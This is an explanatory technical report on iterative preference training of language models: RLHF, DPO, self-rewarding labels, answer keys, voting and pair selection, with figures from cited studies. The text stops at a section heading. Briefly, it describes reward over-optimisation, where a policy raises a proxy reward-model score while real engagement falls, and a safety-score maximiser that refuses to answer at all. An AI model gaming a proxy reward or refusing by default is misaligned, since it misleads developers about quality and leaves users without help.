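# Reusing model-generated data in iterative preference learning, and reward over-optimisation

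## How preference training in rounds works

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which developers use comparisons between answers to change the model's behaviour. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a large body of text, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good example answers. Comparisons are useful because people find them easy to give. Someone who could not write a good summary of a court judgment may still be able to tell which of two summaries is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

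Developers often run preference training in several rounds, which many papers call "iterations". In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts, a judge of some kind compares the answers, and training moves the model towards the better ones. The updated model then answers the next batch. A single pass over a fixed collection of comparisons is simpler and uses fewer resources, but as training changes the model, it starts to write answers unlike any in that collection. Further rounds add comparisons of these new answers.

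### One round

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y. It generates an answer by sampling from this distribution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two answers sampled for the same prompt usually differ, so they can be compared.

A round begins with prompts from a public dataset, paid writers or the users of a product. The policy generates two or more answers to each prompt, and a labeller decides which answer is better. The labeller can be a person, a reward model (a model that has learned from earlier comparisons to score answers), a prompted language model or an automatic check. The chosen answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt form a preference pair. Training on these pairs raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected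 ones, and the trained model becomes the policy for the next round. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes a version in which a reward model forms each pair from the best and worst of several answers, and each round typically uses its own share of the prompts.

### From comparisons to a score

A comparison gives only an order, while most training methods need a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

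P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that people prefer either one is 50%. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The scores therefore rank answers to the same prompt but don't provide a common scale across prompts.

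To build a reward model, developers usually take a fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs one number. They then train this model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the preference pairs. This loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Minimising it means finding the scores that make the labellers' choices most probable.

The resulting score only roughly matches human judgement. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, measured how often Meta's reward model for helpfulness ranked two answers in the same order as the human annotators. Its ranking matched theirs for 80.7% of the pairs in which annotators had called one answer significantly better, but for only 54.7% of those in which they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Guessing would give about 50%. Part of the error comes from the annotators, who often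 disagree with each other on close calls.

Because of this imperfection, researchers distinguish between two rewards. The proxy reward is the score that training directly raises, typically the output of a reward model. The gold reward represents what people really want. It cannot be measured directly, so experimenters often substitute a larger reward model for people, use its judgements as the labels, and check whether the policy still improves according to its scores. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward brings a higher gold reward.

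### The penalty for moving away

If the proxy reward is unreliable far from the data, a policy that simply maximises it is a bad idea. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a safety score, whose maximiser tends to refuse to answer at all. The standard objective therefore contains a second term:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

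Here π₀ is the reference model, which stays fixed and is normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training started. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, computed by averaging log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers that the policy generates. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions coincide. At 1 nat, the policy's answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The number β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat. This penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

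The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference distribution, reweighted in favour of high scores. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Suppose the reference model would write two answers equally often, and their scores differ by 1. With β = 1, the best policy writes the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the value that Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments, it writes it about 22,000 times as often. So a penalty does not guarantee that the policy stays close to where it began.

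### Reinforcement learning and DPO

Reinforcement learning approaches this optimum by trial and error. During training, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes answers that scored better than expected more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm, needs an extra network to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no such network because it draws a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their mean score as the expected score. In both cases, the reward model can score answers that no labeller has seen. This is a strength of the method, but it becomes a weakness if those scores are wrong.

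Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes another route to the same optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula for the best policy around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all:

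loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) )

Each log-ratio measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. Multiplied by β, it serves as the policy's implicit score for that answer. Applying σ to the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score gives the policy's predicted probability that the chosen answer wins, and the loss is small when that probability is high. At the start, the policy and reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the prediction rises only to 53% with β = 0.1, so minimising the loss still widens the gap.

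Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs that the implicit scores rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more.

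DPO needs no generation during training, no reward model and no extra network to estimate expected scores. It uses only the policy and the fixed reference model, and the pairs can come from any model. In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did and matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue. But DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning only in an ideal case. Xiong and colleagues point out that it would need pairs covering the whole space of prompts and answers to be sure of reaching the best policy. Real datasets cover only a small part of that space, so where the pairs come from matters a good deal.

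### Offline, iterative and online training

On-policy data consists of answers that the current policy wrote. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses the term slightly more broadly, to include answers from a recent checkpoint. Answers from older versions, other models or people are off-policy. Offline training uses one fixed dataset throughout, so even answers that were on-policy at first become off-policy as the policy changes. Iterative training generates fresh answers every round, and fully online training generates them at every update step.

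These are points on a scale, which Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and varied the number of update steps between refreshes, when the copy of the model that generates answers receives the latest weights. The labels came from an automatic check against known solutions for mathematics and from a reward model for open-ended requests.

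| Training | Steps between refreshes | Math500, correct | AlpacaEval, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | no refresh | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Refreshing the data helped on both tasks, and far more on open-ended requests. The frequency of refreshing mattered much less. With 100 steps between refreshes, DPO reached 58.9% on Math500, which is within the margin of error of fully online training. The mathematics scores are the firmer evidence, since an answer is right or wrong. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judged a policy that had trained on another model's scores, so some of that very large gain may reflect biases that the two automatic judges share. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise that takes less computation, which is to generate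 one batch of on-policy answers before training begins or resumes and mix it with the existing off-policy pairs.

Terminology varies between papers. Some use "online" for what this report calls iterative training, and Xiong and colleagues call a method offline whenever it collects no new human labels, even if the policy generates new answers throughout.

### Why developers began to train in rounds

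Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and detailed account. The researchers had noticed that their reward models became less trustworthy at high scores, and they put this down to a lack of data. Most of the comparisons were of answers from weaker models, while reinforcement learning pushed the policy towards answers better than nearly all of those, where the reward model had little data to go on. About once a week, they deployed the best policy they had, had roughly the same crowd of workers compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.

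The new policies did better, but they also had more training data and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test for helpfulness. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. They trained another on the same number, split equally among comparisons from that collection, comparisons of answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of answers from the policies of later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Fresher and better answers thus improved the policy more than additional comparisons from the original collection did, although the test does not separate the effect of the later rounds from that of the picked answers.

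Meta used the same approach for Llama 2 in 2023. Touvron and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. They explained that the policy's answers change as it is trained, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of answers it was not trained on. They therefore collected comparisons of the latest version's answers before training each new version. They trained the early versions to imitate the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, and used PPO only towards the end.

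Xiong and colleagues then applied the idea to DPO, in one of the first studies of iterative DPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. Offline DPO received 77,000 labelled pairs at once. The iterative version started with 25,000 and used the remaining 52,000 labels for fresh answers over three rounds. With the same number of labels, it reached a gold reward of 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO. It also scored higher on prompts from a different dataset (2.46 against 1.71), and its answers were only slightly longer, so length alone is unlikely to explain the advantage. But the same reward model supplied every label and measured the results, so the experiment only shows how well rounds work when the labels are correct by definition.

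### A recent recipe from a laboratory

Production systems combine these pieces. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions, starting in January 2024. The aim was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people chat with the characters, which is a narrower goal than answering well.

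A cycle starts when a new version of the model goes into use. Meta filters and samples the conversations, and annotators rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are. Meta then trains new reward models on all the comparisons gathered so far. These models score several candidate replies to recent user prompts. If the best ones clear a threshold, they become examples for supervised fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Meta next applies a small amount of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems. Online reinforcement learning then raises the reward model's scores for the replies, at first with an online form of DPO and later with GRPO. Finally, Meta tests the candidate version offline and then in a seven-day trial on randomly selected users.

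This project's records show how quickly a reward model loses accuracy on new comparisons. The September 2024 model ordered 72.5% of pairs correctly on its own batch, but only 56% to 58% on the next three. On comparisons from annotators' live chats with the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, no better than chance. The December model scored 74.2% on the December batch and lost no accuracy on the September one. Users and the product changed between batches as well as the policy, so these figures overstate the effect of policy drift. The developer faces the same loss of accuracy whatever the cause.

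Stale prompts also led to worse results. Nie and colleagues ran reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version of the model and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In the user trial, the model trained on recent prompts got 10.6% more engagement per active user.

### Two questions about the loop

In most of this history, people kept supplying judgements, which is slow and expensive. An automatic labeller lets the loop run without them. In experiments on models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that three rounds of iterative DPO with such labels outperformed offline DPO from the same initial data. As they point out, this is puzzling, because the labels from a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than that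 set did, so relabelling should add nothing. They attribute part of the gain to the separate reward model, which scored new answers more accurately than the implicit scores inside a DPO policy. On that account, the loop makes better use of the old comparisons without adding new ones. The first question to settle is how far this can go without new human judgements.

Training can go wrong when a loop keeps raising one score, as it did with Meta's twelfth version. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored this version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

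## Making preference pairs without new human labels

Without new human labels, an automatic labeller has to decide which of two answers is better. Some labellers use information from outside the policy, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem. Others use only what the policy, or an old reward model, has already learned. Both kinds have raised benchmark scores, so a higher score does not show which kind was used.

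### A frozen reward model

Developers often label new pairs with a reward model that they train once on existing comparisons and then leave unchanged. The reward model can score any answer the policy writes, so it can label any number of new pairs without more human comparisons.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied this recipe on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters and Mistral models with 7 billion. The main labeller was ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, and the trained policies were tested on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers, and a statistical correction offsets the judge's preference for long answers. AlpacaEval figures below are win rates after this correction unless otherwise stated. The paper quotes a win rate of 48.2% from earlier work for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after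 DPO on the best and worst of five answers per prompt. Without that training, the same model scores 22.9% on the leaderboard reproduced in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The win rate more than doubled with no new human labels, though part of the gain may reflect preferences that the reward model and GPT-4 share.

Whether such labels add information depends on which comparisons the reward model learned from. An external reward model may have learned from comparisons that were not in the policy's training data, and its labels then add information from them. If the policy has already trained on the same comparisons, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the labels can only make better use of them.

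### The policy's own implicit score

After DPO, a policy can also label its own answers with its implicit score. Chen and colleagues built a method called DICE on this idea. They start from a policy that has had one round of DPO, sample 16 answers to each prompt, and compute for each answer:

score(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − α × length(y)

Here π is the current policy and π_ref is the model its latest round of DPO started from. The first term is high for answers that the latest training made more probable. The term containing Z(x) cancels, as in the DPO loss. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers then form a preference pair for further DPO.

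The score reflects only the most recent round of training. In the first round of DICE, it reflects the preference labels used in the original DPO training. In the second, it reflects training on the policy's own labels, so outside judgements affect it only indirectly or through original pairs that the developers mix back in. Chen and colleagues describe the original labels as human preferences, but they come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model rated the answers.

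The second term of the formula corrects for length. Without it, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, and training on such pairs teaches a policy to be wordy. Chen and colleagues search for the α that brings the average difference closest to zero. With α = 0.023, it fell to −21 characters. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral, started with a win rate of 12.7%. One round of training on self-labelled pairs alone raised that to 13.3% without the correction and to 18.9% with it. With α doubled, the win rate reached only 14.4%, because the answers became very short.

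After two rounds with the full method, Zephyr reached 20.7%, and a Llama 3 model rose from 18.2% to 27.6%. When Chen and colleagues instead gave both models the same amount of further DPO on the original pairs, Llama improved to 21.0%, but Zephyr fell to 5.0%. Fresh answers therefore account for much of the benefit, even though the policy itself labelled them. Chen and colleagues saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds.

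They also tested the labels directly. The implicit score agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed on 65.6%. The test favours the implicit score, because the pairs came from DICE's own training set, which consists of the answers that the implicit score, after the length correction, had placed furthest apart. Any labeller is more accurate on pairs it scores far apart. With only 500 pairs, the lead over the reward model trained on 555,000 comparisons could also be chance. The result therefore may not contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found the separate reward model more accurate on new answers.

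### The policy as its own judge

A language model can also grade answers when prompted. In self-rewarding language models, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy writes several answers and then scores each one by following marking instructions. The scores determine the pairs for DPO. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of evaluation, and created new prompts in every round. Since the same model writes and grades the answers, a round of training can change both abilities.

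This labeller draws on whatever the model has learned about good and bad answers during and after pretraining. Some of that knowledge may not show in the model's own writing. For example, a model that often fails to state its assumptions may still grade an answer lower for the same omission. Training on these labels can then lead the model to apply that knowledge when it writes.

Chen and colleagues compared DICE with a version of this method that used the policy as a judge without special training for the task. This may make the original method look weaker than it is.

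| Labels used for two further rounds | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Original pairs again | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Policy prompted as judge | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| Implicit score (DICE) | 20.7% | 27.6% |

Chen and colleagues suspect that the grades were too coarse. Their prompt asks for a whole number from 0 to 5, so several good answers can easily receive the same grade. Self-judging raised Zephyr's win rate from 10.7% to 17.9% before the correction for length, but most of that gain disappeared after the correction.

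Later versions have mostly tried to make the labels more consistent. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that adds a penalty to keep the rewards consistent from round to round, and others that extend the method to models that take images as well as text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes schemes in which a model also learns to evaluate its own evaluations. Such schemes may make a model's judgments more consistent, but the model can still make the same mistakes every time.

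### Answer keys, tests and votes

For some tasks, a short program can do the labelling. Pang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), trained the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on about 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each round, the policy generated 30 solutions to every problem, and a script compared the final number in each with the answer key. Each pair consisted of a solution with the right number and one with a wrong number. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the right ones, so every problem had at least one. Each round produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

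Accuracy on unseen problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. The gains may have shrunk because the set of problems was fixed. Adding more pairs from the same policy helped less than running a new round. A single round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two rounds.

Plain DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8%. The probability of the chosen solutions fell during training, which the DPO loss allows. Pang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, the average −log π per token of the chosen solution. Minimising this term makes the chosen solution more probable. Training on the same pairs with this term reached 73.1%. Researchers have since used the same kind of check as the reward in reinforcement learning, including in the GRPO runs of Lanchantin and colleagues.

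These labels still depend on human work, because people wrote the answer key. But they do that work once per problem, and the same key then works for any number of new solutions. The check covers only the final number, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning still counts as right.

Many problems have no answer key. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, tried two substitutes. The first treats the answer of a stronger model, GPT-4o, as correct. The second, voting, has the policy solve each problem many times and treats the most common answer as correct. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rose from 53.8% to 55.0% with GPT-4o's answers, then to 57.8% over five rounds of voting. Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, rose from 61.4% to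 66.7% with GPT-4o's answers, then to 68.6% after two rounds of voting, but a third round brought no gain.

Voting is harder to apply to programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Jiao and colleagues compare the programs' outputs. A language model first writes test inputs for a problem, and several candidate programs then run on each input. The most common output becomes the expected output for that input, and a new program's score is the share of these tests it passes. If the candidate programs come from the policy, the expected outputs also come from the policy.

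Many of those outputs were wrong. When Jiao and colleagues ran known correct programs on the tests, the programs passed 82.4% of the tests built from GPT-4o's programs, but only 62.7% of those built from the policy's. Even so, the policy's tests were slightly more useful for training than the original human-made ones. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% before training, 16.9% after training with the original tests and 17.4% with its own. Jiao and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger number of generated tests, about ten per problem compared with five original ones. When they cut the generated tests to the same number as the originals, the score dropped to 14.8%, below the starting point.

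### Answers with and without a hint

Open-ended requests have no answer key and no final answer to vote on. For these, *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes pairs by giving the policy a hint for one answer and not the other. A second model, the proposer, invents each request and a short hint on how to answer it well. The answer written with the hint becomes the chosen one and the other the rejected one, without a judge comparing them. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the chosen answer even when it sees only the request.

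Reinforcement learning trains the proposer to find requests and hints that make a difference. Its reward is the average, over the tokens of the unhinted answer, of the following quantity:

log π(token | request, earlier tokens) − log π(token | request, hint, earlier tokens)

Huang and colleagues call this average Hint-δ. It is near zero if the hint changes nothing. A value of 0.05, typical of the pairs they used, means the hint makes each token of the unhinted answer about 5% less probable. Further terms penalise long hints and repeated requests.

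To train the policy itself, the researchers kept only the half of the pairs with the lower values. A very high value can mean that the hint gave the answer away, or that the hinted answer is too unlike the policy's normal writing to learn from safely. The filter made little difference in their tests, where the average over seven measures was 35.0% with it and 34.7% without it.

The gains were small and uneven. After two rounds, the average score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had risen from 34.0% to 35.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's had risen from 42.8% to 43.9%. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, while Qwen's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. Qwen's largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where its accuracy rose from 7.2% to 12.4%.

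The method's weak point is its assumption that a hint improves the answer. Hint-δ measures how far a hint moves the policy from what it would otherwise have written, and both misleading and helpful hints can move it. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method comes close to the best policy, but the bound includes an error term for pairs in which the hinted answer is not better. They assume that this term is small, since nothing in the loop measures it. The proposer starts as a copy of a language model much like the policy, so its hints mostly bring out knowledge such a model already has.

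### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

It may seem odd that a model can improve by rewarding itself. Fu and colleagues offer a mathematical account, for which they replace the judge by something simpler. The reward for an answer in round t is the log-probability that the current policy gives it:

r_t(x, y) = log π_t(y|x)

The policy samples pairs of answers, this reward scores them, and a DPO-style loss trains the next policy with the current one as its reference. If training reached the optimum exactly, the new probabilities would be proportional to the old ones raised to the power 1 + 1/β. Suppose a policy gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and β = 1. One round squares these and rescales them to 66%, 24% and 11%. The most likely answer reaches 87% after a second round and 98% after a third, whether or not it is correct.

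How well this works from finite data depends, in the theory, on how concentrated the policy is to begin with. Fu and colleagues measure this by the policy condition number:

κ_t = average over prompts of 1 / π_t(y*|x)

where y* is the answer that the policy finds most probable. If y* always has a probability of one half, κ is 2. For long answers it can be enormous. If the most probable token never has a probability above 0.9, an answer of 100 tokens already gives a κ of at least 37,000.

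The first main result concerns a single round with n samples. Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the new policy gives its own favourite answer a probability of one half or less. They show that there are hard cases in which, whatever the training algorithm, the share of failures is at least of the order of

√(κ₀ × log|Π| / n)

where κ₀ belongs to the starting model and |Π| is the number of policies among which training can choose. When κ₀ log|Π| is about as large as n, a single round fails on a fixed share of prompts however good the algorithm. This is a worst case and does not describe what a typical round does.

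For T rounds they prove an upper bound. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its favourite a probability of 1 − ε or less is at most of the order of

(1 / (γε√n)) × [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The number c is the lowest probability that the policy gives to its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and that term shrinks exponentially as T grows. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude from this that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

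The definitions weaken that conclusion. Because c is a lower bound on π(y*|x) for every prompt and round, including the starting model's, 1/π₀(y*|x) is at most 1/c for every prompt, and so is its average, κ₀. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, even after one round, and removing it at most halves the bound. The theorem also assumes that the policy stays reasonably confident throughout, although it is meant to explain why confidence grows.

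The favourite answer y* is the one to which the policy assigns the highest probability. The theorem involves neither human preferences nor correctness, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an outside preference. The theory guarantees only that the policy becomes self-consistent. This helps if its favourite answers tend to be good, and Fu and colleagues cite experiments on reasoning in which log-probability worked better as a reward than trained reward models did. However, Chen, Wang and Qu report work on self-rewarding reinforcement learning in which rewards tied to confidence reinforced the model's most confident mistakes. The theory also does not directly cover DICE or self-judging, because their scores are not plain log-probabilities.

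### From scores to pairs

Once every answer has a score, developers have to decide which answers to pair. They usually take the highest and the lowest. Xiao and colleagues found that drawing more samples under this rule did not improve results, even though the best of 200 answers should be better than the best of five. As they went from 5 to 200 samples per prompt, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell, and those of the other models fluctuated or eventually declined.

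To find out why, they drew 200 answers per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. They then picked the lowest-scoring answer, the highest-scoring answer, and the five nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven answers allow 21 pairings, and the researchers trained one policy on each pairing for each of four starting models. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates for the policies trained with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one.

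| Rejected answer | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Near μ − 2σ | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| Near μ − σ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Near μ | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| Near μ + σ | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

A rejected answer near μ − 2σ worked best for all four models. For the two Llama models, though, anything from μ − 2σ up to the mean did almost as well, and with 805 questions a difference of a point or so may be noise. The evidence is clearer for avoiding both extremes. The policy learns little when the rejected answer is almost as good as the chosen one, and the task is too easy when it is the very worst. Of the six pairings that Xiao and colleagues tracked, the highest-scoring answer against the lowest produced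 the smallest DPO loss but not the best policy, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

This also explains why the usual rule gets worse with more samples. Extra samples improve the chosen answer, but they also move the rejected one further into the lower tail. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below.

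Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the best of all n answers with the worst of five random ones. With 400 samples, this gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% from pairing the best with the worst of all 400. They treat the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although under a normal distribution it is usually closer to μ − σ. Results improved as n grew, but more slowly at higher n, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct did slightly worse with 200 samples than with 100. With a second reward model, Skywork, results also rose and then levelled off.

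*Finding the Sweet Spot* emphasises the rejected answer, whereas *What Matters in Data for DPO?* emphasises the chosen one. The second study used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. When the best answer was always the chosen one, the AlpacaEval win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the rejected answer varied. When the worst answer was always the rejected one, improving the chosen answer raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Widening the score gap without changing the chosen answers gave a gain of 0.8 to 1.4 points.

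The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the worst of five answers is seldom as extreme as the worst of 200, so the second study hardly tested the range where Xiao and colleagues saw harm. Both found that improving the chosen answer helps. A developer with spare computing time should therefore use it to find a better chosen answer, and take any rejected answer that is clearly but not extremely worse.

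Score-gap filters discard pairs whose scores are too close, so that the rejected response is clearly worse. For programs, Jiao and colleagues require the chosen program to pass a minimum share of the tests and to beat the rejected one by a set margin. They don't require it to pass every test, because some tests are wrong and a correct program would fail them. With an answer key, any right solution can be paired with any wrong one. If the solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong, the problem yields no pair unless someone supplies a solution of the missing kind.

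### One problem, eight answers

Preference pairs depend heavily on the labeller. For example, suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 42, and a reward model scores them.

| Solution | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 8.0 |
| B | 42 | 7.0 |
| C | 36 | 6.5 |
| D | 36 | 6.0 |
| E | 42 | 5.5 |
| F | 36 | 5.0 |
| G | 42 | 4.0 |
| H | none | 2.0 |

Pairing the highest score with the lowest gives A over H. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 6 implies that people would prefer A 99.8% of the time. They might well prefer it, since A at least gives a result, but the pair also trains the policy towards a wrong solution. Xiao and colleagues favour rejecting the solution at μ − 2σ. The scores have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.75, so that solution is H and the pair is the same. With so few samples, their advice changes little. If the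 rejected solution is instead the worst of five random ones, it is H five times out of eight and usually G otherwise. Training on A over G would be harmful, because G is right and A is wrong.

A filter that requires a score gap of at least 3 keeps 9 of the 28 possible pairs. It removes A over B, where the scores are close and in the wrong order, but keeps A over G. The reward model can rank two responses wrongly even when their scores are far apart.

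An answer key marks solutions B, E and G as correct and the other five as incorrect, which allows 15 pairs that each prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. One of these pairs prefers B to A, whereas the reward model ranked A above B. The key gives no information about whether B is better written than E.

Four of the eight solutions give 36 and three give the correct answer, 42, so 36 wins the vote and is treated as correct. In 12 of the 16 resulting pairs, the preferred solution is wrong and the rejected one is right, and training on them would make the policy more consistently wrong. If one of the four had given 42 instead, 42 would have won. Developers can guard against such cases by discarding problems on which the vote is close. Jiao and colleagues found that a vote was more reliable when a larger share of the samples agreed.

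### Outside information and old information

In the example, only the answer key can correct a mistake that the policy usually makes, because it contains a fact that the policy lacks. Human-made tests of a program, GPT-4o's answers when it is the stronger model, and a reward model trained on comparisons new to the policy also contain information that the policy lacks. In their pure form, the implicit score, the self-judge, the vote and the hint use only what the model has already learned. Some methods combine both kinds of information. In the code experiments by Jiao and colleagues, the policy's own programs determined the expected outputs, but GPT-4o wrote many of the test inputs, and running the programs showed what they actually did.

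Labels that add no new information can still help, because a single answer does not always reflect everything a model has learned. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Pang and colleagues started from solved 55.6% of the school problems with a single answer, but 70.7% with a majority vote among 32. Training on the majority answers could teach the model to give them at the first attempt. Training with the answer key raised single-answer accuracy to 81.6%, well above the 70.7% that voting reached at the start. Several rounds of training on votes might also have passed 70.7%, since a better policy produces better majority answers, but voting cannot directly correct an error that most of the samples share.

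Chen, Wang and Qu rank such signals by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests and other checks that run the output, then reward models and prompted judges, and finally a model's own confidence or the consistency of its answers. They observe that methods with more reliable signals have shown stronger self-improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern and have not measured it. The most reliable checks also cover the fewest tasks. Proof checkers, for example, cannot grade a personal letter.

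They also cite an experiment that isolates the effect of an outside check, although it involved no training. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers ten times. Without outside feedback, the amount of new information per revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly reworded their existing answers. A single verification step at the third revision was enough to make them add new information again. How much outside checking a training loop needs is still unknown.

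## Keeping, mixing and discarding answers from earlier rounds

When a round ends, the developer has prompts, answers, labels and often the probability the policy assigned to each answer. Reusing some of this data in the next round saves computing time or labelling work. But training has changed the policy, so its old answers are no longer a representative sample of what it now produces.

### What a round leaves behind

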